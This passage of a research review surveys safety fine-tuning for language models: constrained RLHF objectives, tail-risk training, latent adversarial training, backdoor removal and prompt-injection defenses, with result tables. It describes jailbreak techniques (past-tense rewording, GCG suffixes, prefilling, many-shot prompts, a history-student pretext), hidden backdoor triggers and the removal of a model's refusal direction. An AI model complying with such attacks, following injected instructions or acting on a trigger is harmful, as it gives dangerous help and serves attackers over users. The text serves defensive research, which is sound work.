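At each step, the program samples a batch of responses and sorts them into safe and unsafe. It trains only for helpfulness on the safe responses. On the unsafe ones, it gives helpfulness a weight of $1/(1+\lambda)$ and cost a weight of $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, so with $\lambda=4$, cost gets 80%. Each violation raises $\lambda$, and nothing lowers it.

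If $\lambda$ can grow without limit, this problem is equivalent to the strict one that requires every response to be safe. In practice, RePO caps $\lambda$ and estimates the penalty from samples, so a harmful response that appears once in 10,000 samples still has little influence on training. RePO is still a volume objective, though safe responses can no longer cancel out harmful ones.

The next table compares RePO with Safe RLHF and SACPO, which uses a form of DPO to train for safety and helpfulness one after the other. The cost model judged responses to held-out prompts from the training dataset. GPT-4 judged responses to prompts drawn mostly from other collections.

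| Model and training | Change in helpfulness | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before | – | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% |
| RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, before | – | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
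| SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% |
| RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

Safe RLHF brought Llama's average cost far below zero, but 23% of responses were still unsafe. RePO cut that share to less than 9% without reducing helpfulness. The Llama comparison is fairer because the Alpaca versions of Safe RLHF and SACPO were models that other teams had trained and released. The cost model that judged safety was also used in training, which may partly explain why GPT-4 found fewer safe responses. None of these tests used jailbreaks.

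Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, also penalize only violations, but they apply the cutoff after averaging:

$$\max_\theta\; J_R(\theta)-\lambda\max\big(J_C(\theta),\,0\big)$$

In the two-prompt example, this penalty would be zero. But their cost model gives scores between 0 and 1, which limits how much safe responses can offset. A set of nine perfectly safe responses and one fully harmful one still meets a threshold of 0.1, so the constraint works much like a limit on the rate of harm. The "certificate" is a theorem that the best solution exceeds the threshold on average by at most a chosen amount. Pandit and colleagues decided against a limit on each response because they expected training on the largest violation to be brittle. Human judges preferred their model's answers in about 60% of comparisons, on both ordinary and jailbreak prompts, though this doesn't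 show how often the jailbreaks succeeded.

They also question the cost model in Safe RLHF. Ten responses to one prompt produce 45 pairwise comparisons but only ten safety labels, so the comparisons can push a safe response's score above zero, into the unsafe range, merely because other responses were safer. The cost model also reacted to alarming words, and scored a refusal as unsafe when it called social engineering "dangerous and unethical". Any of these objectives, including RePO, can reduce only the harm that its cost model detects.

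### Giving more weight to the worst responses

Other researchers have put more weight on the tail of the cost distribution, as CVaR training does for image classifiers. In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) first train on whole batches, so that the model learns what a good response looks like. They then gradually narrow training to the fraction $\alpha$ of responses with the lowest rewards in each batch.

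The experiments used GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. The models had to continue negative movie reviews positively and toxic comments politely. In the highlighted GPT-2 results, CVaR training scored better than ordinary RLHF, with the largest gains on the most negative or toxic prompts. One review began by calling a film awful and its plot stupid. The ordinary RLHF model's continuation had a sentiment score of −1.50, while the CVaR-trained model called the film fantastic and scored 0.69. The score rewards that contradiction, so it is a poor measure of whether the response is sensible. The prompts were hostile but not designed to get past a refusal.

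Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address a different weakness of Safe RLHF. A model can meet the average constraint on its training samples by luck. They therefore train with a stricter limit and then test the finished model on $m$ held-out prompts. If the costs have mean $\bar c$ and standard deviation $s$, the model passes only if

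$$\bar c+\frac{s}{\sqrt m}\;t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\;\le\;\tau$$

Here $\tau$ is the cost limit, and $t$ is a number from Student's t-distribution that makes the chance of wrongly passing a model at most $\delta$. If the model fails, the method returns no model.

This guarantee covers the mean cost, not the tail. Suppose that 4,000 test responses have a mean cost of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. With $\delta=0.1$, the left side is −0.80, which is below a limit of zero, so the model passes. But if the costs follow a bell curve, 46% of its responses are harmful.

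In 30 training runs with $\delta=0.1$, the method never returned a model above the limit. In a comparison at five limits, with one run each, it met all five, while Safe RLHF met only the three loosest. GPT-4 judged the method's responses to 100 new prompts less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 46% of cases and more harmful in 29%. The guarantee assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee can weaken if people rephrase requests to avoid detection, but they did not test this.

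A 2026 method controls the whole distribution of costs instead of its mean. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the new model with the model before safety training at every *quantile*. The quantile $Q(q)$ is the cost that a fraction $q$ of responses don't exceed. The new model *stochastically dominates* in safety if its cost is no higher at any quantile. Because this is hard to enforce exactly, they require a minimum total improvement:

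$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_\theta(q),\,0\big)\,dq\;\ge\;\kappa$$

Equal weights $w(q)$ treat all quantiles alike, while weights only on the highest quantiles target CVaR.

The formula counts improvements and ignores quantiles that got worse, so gains on some responses can again make up for greater harm in others. Suppose half of the original responses cost 0 and half cost 5, and the new model's costs are −20 and 8. With equal weights, the total improvement is 10, which meets the $\kappa=10$ used in the experiments, even though the harmful half became more harmful. The proof of lower risk therefore also requires that the worsening not outweigh the improvement. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues report that the worsening typically shrinks toward zero by the end of training.

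They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B with seven weightings, five of which appear below. The first column of results gives the share of responses to held-out prompts that the cost model classified as safe, which was 93% for Safe RLHF. The other columns show how often GPT-4o-mini rated the new model's response less or more harmful than Safe RLHF's on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests not used in training.

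| Weighting of quantiles | Safe responses | Less harmful | More harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| Concentrated at one quantile | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| Worst fraction only (CVaR) | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| Rising as a power of $q$ | 96% | 30.4% | 20.7% |
| Rising exponentially | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |

Weighting worse responses more heavily did better than weighting all responses equally, but the advantage over Safe RLHF is modest. For CVaR, the difference on HarmBench is smaller than the variation between training runs. CVaR training improved the tail, but it gave a higher average cost and less helpful answers than Safe RLHF. HarmBench tests models on unfamiliar prompts, but every model received the same ones, so an attacker who adapted the wording to each model could do better.

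Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, make the degree of caution adjustable after training. The model receives a risk level $\alpha$ along with the prompt, and training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(G(x,Y;\alpha)\big)\Big]$$

where $Y$ is a sampled response and $G$ is its reward after the penalty for moving away from the original model. CVaR here is the average over the lowest rewards. The method takes the worst responses to each prompt separately and then averages over prompts, whereas Chaudhary and colleagues pool the whole batch. Pooling can concentrate training on a few prompts that nearly always go wrong. Separate tails give every prompt's worst responses some weight.

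The researchers trained a model with 70 million parameters at five risk levels and tested it at four levels in between. On a harmfulness task where higher scores are safer, its worst 20% of responses averaged 8.54, while those of a model trained for that level alone averaged 8.58. A model trained on the worst 90%, which is close to ordinary averaging, scored only 5.57. The model trained on the worst 10% beat the one trained on the worst 90% even over the worst 80% of responses, 9.14 to 8.74. On the movie reviews, however, the model trained on the worst 10% did less well over the worst 80%, so how much training on the worst cases hurts broader performance depends on the task. None of these tests included jailbreaks. Conditioning on $\alpha$ added about 1% to the number of parameters and 8% to training time.

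Even a small $\alpha$ can give very rare failures little weight. With a yes-or-no score, a harmful response with a probability of one in 10,000 makes up only a thousandth of the worst 10% of responses.

### When requests moved to the past tense

In 2024, very small wording changes often caused refusals to fail. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. For example, a request for instructions to make a Molotov cocktail became a question about how people used to make one. The researchers tried up to 20 rewordings per request and counted the attack as successful if GPT-4 judged at least one response to be a jailbreak. They then repeated the test with the future tense.

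| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0% | 74% | 59% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6% | 82% | 39% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% |

The rates depend on the judge. GPT-4o's was 65% instead of 88% when Llama-3 70B was the judge. Repeated attempts explain only part of the increase, since a single past-tense rewording worked on GPT-4o 57% of the time. About one request in eight failed on all 20 attempts, whereas practically every request would have succeeded at least once if each rewording had an independent 57% chance.

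GPT-4o was much more resistant than GPT-3.5 Turbo to a better-known attack. Gibberish suffixes that researchers had optimized on another model succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% of requests to GPT-4o, according to the Llama judge. By the same judge, past-tense requests succeeded 47% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% on GPT-4o. Developers could therefore infer little about a model's resistance to a new attack from progress against a familiar one.

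Developers could fix the past-tense failure with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 requests, each paired with a refusal, and mixed in different amounts of normal conversation. They tested the fine-tuned models on the other 50 requests and measured over-refusal on harmless requests about similar topics.

| Refusals in the fine-tuning data | Successful past-tense attacks | Harmless requests refused |
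|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The fix worked on new requests, but they used the same kind of attack as in training. The mixture that first stopped the attacks also made the model refuse more than a fifth of the harmless requests. The researchers expect more data to improve this trade-off.

Companies have since replaced these models, so the rates are history, though Hu and colleagues still cited the weakness in 2026.

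### Averaging or missing phrasings?

Supervised fine-tuning minimizes an average over its training examples. The attack stopped working once those examples included past-tense requests, which suggests that their absence was the main cause. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also attribute the failure to the training data. They suggest that refusal training carries over well from English to other languages because models represent the same idea similarly in different languages, but that models need to represent the past and present differently.

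R2D2's result fits this explanation. Its developers had used adversarial fine-tuning against optimized suffixes, but it still failed on 98% of past-tense requests. It was also the weakest model on direct requests, so this one comparison can't separate the effect of the training objective from that of the underlying model.

Weighting examples differently matters only if the training data include some of the relevant cases. Suppose one in 1,000 training prompts is a past-tense request, and the model fails on all of these and on nothing else. The average failure rate is then 0.1%, which training might neglect, but the failure rate over the worst 1% of prompts is 10%. If the training data contain no past-tense requests, both rates are zero. CVaR, stochastic dominance and RePO all change how much an observed failure counts, so none of them directly penalizes a failure on a phrasing that never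 appears in the training data.

Averaging is a more plausible cause of rare harmful responses to familiar prompts, like those Angell and colleagues found by repeated sampling. Training on more phrasings wouldn't necessarily remove these responses, but giving the worst responses more weight could help if enough of them are sampled during training.

A worst-case objective could cover new wordings if its threat set included every way of phrasing a request. The problem would then be search rather than missing data, and some later methods generate new phrasings for training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest checking the model's outputs or internal activations instead, since recognizing a harmful answer seems easier than anticipating every question that could lead to it.

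However, missing data may not be the whole explanation. Future-tense requests were also unusual, yet they worked less often than past-tense ones on every model in the table. The fine-tuning data may have included more examples of harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or models may have learned to treat questions about history as less dangerous. In the second case, the model recognizes the subject of the request but underestimates the risk of answering.

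### Models that reason about safety rules

Training a model to reason about safety rules before it answers might help with unfamiliar wordings. A rule against giving bomb-making instructions applies whatever tense the request is in, so a model that recognizes the request and applies the rule correctly wouldn't need a training example of each phrasing. OpenAI trained its o1 models this way, with its usage policies as the rules, and reported large improvements on its hardest jailbreak tests.

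These models did worse against past-tense attacks, which in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests succeeded on 84% of requests to o1-mini and 78% of requests to o1-preview, compared with 3% and 2% for direct requests. A separate filter that screened requests before they reached the models blocked 78% of present-tense requests but only 27% of past-tense ones.

The success rates don't show how the models' answers differed in content. Many of o1's answers were general, such as advice on how to write an article instead of the harmful article itself, and did not meet OpenAI's own definition of a jailbreak. Reasoning seemed to make answers less useful to an attacker without making refusals much more common.

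Summaries of the models' reasoning help explain this. The models often noted that a past-tense request might be harmful, then treated it as a historical question and answered it. Since they had apparently recognized the danger in these cases despite the unfamiliar wording, a clearer rule about how much detail a historical answer may contain might help them more than additional past-tense examples.

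## How does latent adversarial training look for the worst case?

Latent adversarial training (LAT) searches for small changes to a language model's internal activations that would make the model carry out a harmful request, then trains the model to refuse despite them. This takes hundreds of times less computation than searching for harmful prompts, and in tests on small models LAT protected better against text attacks than refusal training alone. The main doubt is whether the activations it finds resemble those real attacks produce.

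### Why searching over text is slow and incomplete

Text changes only in whole tokens, so a search can't improve an attack in small steps as it can with an image. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ possible suffixes of 20 tokens. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) narrows the search by using the slope of the loss to suggest replacement tokens, then runs the model on many of them and keeps the best. Even so, a single attack can take hundreds of thousands of model runs, as Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) note in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*.

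R2D2, which HarmBench's developers released in 2024, reduced GCG's computation just enough to make it usable in training. It keeps a pool of suffixes and improves them a little at a time instead of starting over. Each example still takes 2,565 forward passes through the model and 5 backward passes, which calculate slopes. A single weight update took 26 minutes on one graphics processor.

Attackers can also do much more than add suffixes. *MixAT* (2025) distinguishes token-level attacks, which change or add individual tokens, from prompt-level attacks, which reword the whole request. R2D2 trains only on token-level attacks, and past-tense rewordings defeated it almost every time. Xhonneux and colleagues found that R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but would explain how to build a bomb if the user asked politely. The harmful requests in its training data were nearly all commands, so it had apparently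 learned to refuse commands.

The length of the suffix seems to matter less than its kind. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes evidence that training on suffixes of one length can protect against longer suffixes, whose length grows as the square of the training length.

### From tokens to embeddings

Continuous adversarial training (CAT) perturbs the tokens' embeddings instead of the tokens. These are the lists of numbers that the model looks up for each token before doing anything else, and a program can change them by any amount. Let $x$ be a harmful request, $E(x)$ its embeddings and $\tilde y$ a harmful answer. Xhonneux and colleagues search for the perturbation that makes the harmful answer most likely, moving each token's embedding by a distance of at most $\epsilon$:

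$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}\; \ln \pi_\theta\big(\tilde y \mid E(x)+\delta\big)$$

The search takes ten steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), the method used on images. The developer then trains the model with the perturbation in place:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[-\ln \pi_\theta\big(y\mid E(x)+\delta^*\big) + \ln \pi_\theta\big(\tilde y\mid E(x)+\delta^*\big)\Big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{(x',y')\sim D_u}\big[\ln \pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\big]$$

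The first term makes a refusal $y$ more probable, and the second makes the harmful answer less probable. The last term trains the model on a set $D_u$ of ordinary conversations. R2D2 includes a similar term, because without it a model can reduce its loss by refusing everything.

Finding a perturbation takes 20 passes through the model, compared with 2,570 for R2D2, and an update takes 3.2 seconds instead of 26 minutes.

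Xhonneux and colleagues tested five models on 40 harmful requests. CAT made all five more robust to text attacks on average, although it uses no text attacks in training. PAIR, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request, succeeded on 10% of requests to a CAT-trained Zephyr model, compared with 40% for R2D2. PAIR still often succeeded against the CAT-trained Mistral and Phi-3 models.

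A variant called CAPO leaves out the ordinary conversations. It trains the model to prefer the refusal by a set margin, measured against the original model's probabilities, which discourages it from changing too much. No attack in the main tests succeeded against Phi-3 after this training, though with only 40 requests, the true success rate could still be about 7%. Training Gemma with the same loss but no perturbations did not make it more robust, so the benefit came from the search and not just from additional training on refusals.

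### Why changing embeddings might stop text attacks

CAT's success is surprising because its perturbed embeddings don't correspond to text. Xhonneux and colleagues set $\epsilon$ at 5% to 10% of the average embedding's length. Two average-length embeddings at right angles would be 141% of that length apart. The search therefore probably can't reach any other token's embedding, and CAT's threat set may contain no real prompt except the original.

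Robustness to these perturbations correlated with robustness to text attacks. Across versions of Gemma, the correlation between loss under embedding attacks and loss under GCG was 0.99, but the reported significance level implies that only four versions were compared.

Fu and Wang (2026) offer an explanation in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*. They analyze a simplified transformer that reads $N$ solved examples of a regression problem and predicts the answer to a new one. The attacker can change the inputs of the last $M$ examples by up to $\rho$ each. If training perturbed the embeddings by up to $\epsilon$, the error under attack is at most on the order of

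$$\frac{\big(1+M\rho^2/N^2\big)\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4} \;+\; \text{a constant}$$

The $\sigma_i$ are the embedding matrix's singular values, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest. If the singular values stay fixed and $\sigma_{\min}=1$, training with $\epsilon = 0.5$ lowers the fraction by 6%, and training with $\epsilon = 1$ halves it.

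The theorem shows how perturbing embeddings could protect against changes to the input, but it assumes the inputs are numbers that an attacker can adjust gradually, which tokens are not. The singular values also come from the trained model, so they may change with $\epsilon$.

Fu and Wang add a penalty on the variance of the singular values, because the bound is smallest when none of them is very large or very small. They call the result ER-CAT. The table shows the success rate of GCG attacks and, as a measure of usefulness, the "win rate", which is how often a judge model preferred the model's answers to an older model's, adjusted for length.

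| Model | GCG, original | GCG, CAT | GCG, ER-CAT | Win rate, original | Win rate, CAT | Win rate, ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6% | 12.6% | 16.4% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6% | 7.4% | 7.6% | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0% | 23.6% | 15.6% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2% | 3.4% | 2.4% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% | 20.6% | 16.8% | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
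| Gemma-2B | 41.8% | 18.0% | 16.0% | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

CAT made every model more robust but less useful, and Mistral's win rate fell from 91% to 16%. ER-CAT preserved more usefulness than CAT on Vicuna and Mistral, but slightly less on some of the other four models and much less on the rest. The penalty may not have caused the two improvements, because Fu and Wang also weighted the adversarial loss at 0.1 in ER-CAT, compared with 0.5 in CAT. Changing the strength of the penalty made little consistent difference.

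### The two loops of latent adversarial training

LAT perturbs activations deeper in the network. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) developed a version for language models in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* that perturbs the *residual stream*, the running list of numbers for each token that every layer reads and adds to. Perturbing several layers usually worked better than perturbing one, and the researchers settled on four layers spaced roughly evenly through the network. In the jailbreak experiments, these were layers 8, 16, 24 and 30. Each layer's perturbation has its own limit on L2 length, which they chose by trying several values. They perturbed only the activations for the prompt's tokens, not those for the response.

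For each harmful request, the program has a refusal $y$ and a harmful answer $\tilde y$. Let $P_\delta$ be the probability that the model gives a response while the perturbations $\delta$ are in place. The inner loop uses PGD to adjust all four perturbations together so as to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} = -\ln P_\delta(\tilde y) - \ln\big(1-P_\delta(y)\big)$$

The outer loop then keeps the perturbations fixed and adjusts the model's weights to reduce

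$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{model}} = -\ln P_\delta(y) - \ln\big(1-P_\delta(\tilde y)\big) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{benign}}$$

The first two terms are the attack loss with the two responses swapped. Suppose that without a perturbation, the model gives the refusal a probability of 0.9 and the harmful answer 0.01. The two terms add up to 0.12, so ordinary training would change little. If the inner loop then finds a perturbation that changes these probabilities to 0.1 and 0.6, the terms add up to 3.22, and the outer loop has a large error to correct.

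The last term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{benign}}$, uses no perturbations and preserves the model's general ability. It can either reward the model for reproducing good answers to harmless requests or penalize the model for giving different probabilities from the original model's. Sheshadri and colleagues generally got better results with the penalty.

This version is *targeted*, because the search is for changes that make a particular harmful answer more likely. Casper and colleagues used an *untargeted* version, in which the search is only for changes that make the desired response less likely. It requires no examples of harmful answers, but the model could fail to refuse by producing nonsense, which isn't the failure developers worry about. When Sheshadri and colleagues compared the two, untargeted LAT reduced general performance less. It was about as robust or slightly worse against most attacks,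 but much worse against GCG and *prefilling*, in which the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer.

### Failures that no available prompt reveals

Casper and colleagues argue that activations are a better place to search because they represent what the model has extracted from the text. Thousands of differently worded prompts might lead to the same harmful answer through a similar internal state. If a search finds this state, developers can train the model against it without finding any of the prompts.

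The argument for perturbing activations is strongest for hidden triggers, such as a secret 256-bit key that no search over prompts will find. Some activation in the network must carry the result of checking for the key, and a perturbation could set that activation directly. Activation extrapolation would estimate how often such activations occur, while latent adversarial training searches for the most damaging ones.

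Latent adversarial training might make a model less useful by training it against internal states that no prompt could cause. Casper and colleagues try to limit this by keeping each perturbed activation within the range that occurs in the current batch of training examples. However, even if each value is within its range, no prompt may be able to produce the combination.

The search can also miss states that real attacks produce, because it stays close to the activations of the original request. A story or translation containing the same request may lead to activations far outside the search's limit. In Dai and colleagues' terms, such an attack is unforeseen. Searching harder around the same requests won't help, so Hu and colleagues' Distributional Adversarial Training also widens the range of prompts.

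Experiments can test whether these mismatches matter. Casper and colleagues compared three ways of training an ImageNet classifier: ordinary adversarial training, LAT, and random perturbations of its activations. The random perturbations amount to a volume objective over internal states. They then tested the results on 18 kinds of image attack not used in training. LAT produced all of the best combinations of clean accuracy and robustness. Its improvement was 68% larger than that of ordinary adversarial training, measured by the area under the curve of best combinations. On a text classifier, LAT's advantage over embedding perturbations was only about 1%.

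### Results against jailbreaks

Sheshadri and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, then tested them with direct requests and five kinds of attack. The attacks were PAIR, prefilling, GCG, AutoPrompt (an earlier method of optimizing tokens) and many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of a model complying. They combined many-shot jailbreaking with GCG. The table shows success rates, averaged over three training runs for the fine-tuned models. The LAT model was also trained on embedding perturbations.

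| Attack | Llama-3, original | Llama-3, refusal training | Llama-3, LAT | Llama-2, original | Llama-2, R2D2 | Llama-2, embeddings only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% | 17.7% | 6.5% | 3.0% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% | 27.7% | 7.3% | 4.3% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 8.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% | 16.8% | 0.7% | 1.9% |
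| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 20.8% | 2.6% | 0.0% |

On Llama-3, LAT did at least as well as refusal training against every attack. The model scored 61.3% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, after LAT, compared with 63.9% after refusal training, and the LAT model answered 99.8% of harmless requests. On Llama-2, LAT matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure of robustness and general performance. LAT used nine times as much computation as refusal training, while R2D2 used 6,558 times as much.

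The table doesn't show how much of this comes from perturbing the deeper layers. Embedding perturbations alone beat R2D2 on three of the attacks, with the same computation as LAT. The Llama-3 experiments didn't include a model trained with only embedding perturbations. Sheshadri and colleagues report that adding LAT gave the best average robustness on Llama-2.

The success rates also depend on the judge. A different automated judge put GCG's success rate on the original Llama-3 at 59.6% instead of 19.7%, although it ranked the training methods similarly. The researchers estimate that in some cases more than half of the successes were false alarms.

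They also found a jailbreak by hand. The LAT-trained Llama-3 would answer a user who claimed to be studying twentieth-century history and asked about the history of Molotov cocktails and how to make one. This jailbreak resembles the past-tense attacks that defeated refusal training.

### Backdoors and unlearning

A *backdoor* is a hidden trigger that someone has trained into a model. Sheshadri and colleagues tried to remove backdoors from five models that produced harmful answers when a prompt contained a secret phrase. They trained the models on general examples of harmful and harmless answers, without using the secret phrases. A reward model then scored the responses, with higher scores for safer ones.

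For one of these models, responses to prompts with the trigger scored −10.1 on average. Direct preference optimization (DPO) raised the score only to −4.3, while DPO with LAT raised it to 2.5. The LAT-trained model scored 4.0 on prompts without the trigger. LAT greatly improved the results for all five backdoors and usually lowered MMLU scores by less than one point.

A targeted search requires knowing what kind of behavior the triggers cause, and the researchers knew this. A backdoor that made a model write subtly insecure code might survive training against answers to dangerous questions. In some settings, Casper and colleagues found that training with embedding perturbations or untargeted LAT, without the trigger, made a language model respond more strongly to its trigger.

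LAT also helped models unlearn dangerous knowledge, but much of that knowledge was easy to recover. Zephyr-7B originally correctly answered 62.5% of a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology. Training it to do badly on related texts lowered this to 37.4%, and adding LAT lowered it to 26.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers then retrained the models up to 20 times on the same two examples of the forbidden text. Accuracy rose to 63.0% without LAT and 55.4% with it. Across their unlearning experiments on biology and cybersecurity, the retraining undid an average of 75% of the unlearning without LAT and 60% with it.

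### What happens to refusal inside the model

When a language model recognizes a harmful request, its activations shift in a fairly consistent direction. An attacker who has the model's weights can remove this *refusal direction* from the activations and make the model comply. If $\hat r$ is a vector of length 1 in that direction, each activation $h$ becomes

$$h' = h - (\hat r^\top h)\,\hat r$$

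In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) tested whether LAT helps a model keep refusing harmful requests after its refusal direction is removed. They compared the standard Llama-2-7B chat model with one trained on embedding perturbations and one trained with untargeted LAT at the fourth layer. For each model, they found the refusal direction from 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, removed it, and then gave the model 520 harmful requests.

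The model trained on embedding perturbations still refused 38.1% of the requests, compared with 20.4% for the standard model and 16.9% for the LAT model. The 3.5-point gap between the standard and LAT models could be due to chance, but LAT didn't help.

Abbas and colleagues found that LAT concentrated refusal in fewer directions, although they had expected it to spread refusal over many, which would make it harder to remove. Two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in the differences between harmful and harmless requests, compared with 54% in the standard model and 49% in the embedding-trained one. Removing the LAT model's refusal direction was also the most effective way to suppress refusal in all three models. LAT may therefore give a model a clearer internal signal for refusal, which helps against attacks through prompts but gives an attacker with access to the weights an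 easier target.

### Cheaper searches

Some newer methods choose the perturbation in advance instead of searching for the worst one. Jailbreaks often work by making a harmful request look harmless inside the model, so a developer can simulate them by subtracting the refusal direction during training. ReFAT subtracts the whole direction. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) subtracts only the components that differ most consistently between harmful and harmless requests. These methods need no inner loop, but they train the model against one guess about how attacks work, and an attack that works differently may get through.

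Yi and colleagues also try to reduce over-refusal after training. Their system uses a simple classifier to detect requests that only look harmful. For these requests, it shifts the model's activations just far enough for the classifier to classify them as harmless. The classifier learns only from harmless requests, some alarming and some ordinary, so a truly harmful request could trigger the same shift.

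The search for perturbations, LAT's inner loop, accounts for about two-thirds of its computation. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) keep this search but run it on a smaller copy of the model, made by removing a quarter of the neurons in certain layers. They then apply the perturbations to the full model, where they train only a small set of added parameters. The table shows how often GCG fooled models that classified movie reviews as positive or negative, with trillions of operations per training step in parentheses.

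| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| R2D2 | 58% (3,750) | 35% (331) | 19% (162) |
| CAT | 8% (185) | 35% (76) | 19% (32) |
| LAT | 2% (167) | 10% (66) | 14% (29) |
| Cheaper LAT | 15% (140) | 26% (39) | 33% (20) |

One alternative to LAT used 29.6% less computation on average but was less robust on all three models. LAT also outperformed CAT, though it adjusted every weight in the model while CAT adjusted fewer than 1% of them.

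Latent adversarial training leaves a model almost undefended if its search finds only weak perturbations. On Pythia, GCG attacks succeeded 26% of the time when the training search used the full model, and 33% when it used a copy missing the least important quarter of its neurons. The success rate rose to 89% when the copy was missing half its neurons, and to 95% when it was missing a quarter chosen at random.

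### When embedding search did worse than fixed text

An experiment on *prompt injection* gave less encouraging results for embeddings. In this attack, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or file, hoping an AI agent will follow them instead of its user's. An existing defense uses DPO to train models on injections written from fixed templates. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried to strengthen this defense with a search over embeddings.

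The researchers added ten adjustable embeddings to each injection in Llama-3.1-8B's training data. The embeddings started as common words such as "the" and "and", and the program adjusted them for five or ten steps to make the model more likely to follow the injection. The researchers tried both step counts with the embeddings scattered through the injection, placed between two sentences or placed at the end. All six combinations did worse than fixed text, with attack success rates of 2.2% to 7.0%, compared with 1.8% for fixed text. Ten steps always gave a lower rate than five but also reduced the model's general ability. At worst, accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell from 46.7% to 25.9%.

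Chen and colleagues then searched over text instead. One language model proposed injections, another scored the responses, and after 240 attempts the program trained on the best injection. They also changed the training loss. DPO keeps a model close to its original behavior, which in this case includes following injections. Their SecPO loss compares the model's response to an injected input $x_{\text{inj}}$ with the original model's response to the same input without the injection, $x_{\text{clean}}$:

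$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x_{\text{inj}})}{\pi_{\text{orig}}(y\mid x_{\text{clean}})} - \beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(\tilde y\mid x_{\text{inj}})}{\pi_{\text{orig}}(\tilde y\mid x_{\text{clean}})}\right)$$

Here $y$ is a response that ignores the injection, $\tilde y$ is one that follows it, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

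The next table compares the results. Genetic and TAP are searches that try up to 800 injections per task, and PISmith trains a language model to write injections. None of the three attacks appeared in training.

| Training | Fixed attacks | Genetic | TAP | PISmith | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed text, DPO | 1.8% | 89.1% | 84.6% | 95.1% | 46.7% |
| Embedding search, DPO | 2.2–7.0% | – | – | – | 25.9–46.7% |
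| Text search, DPO | 2.3% | 29.2% | 31.9% | 23.5% | 46.2% |
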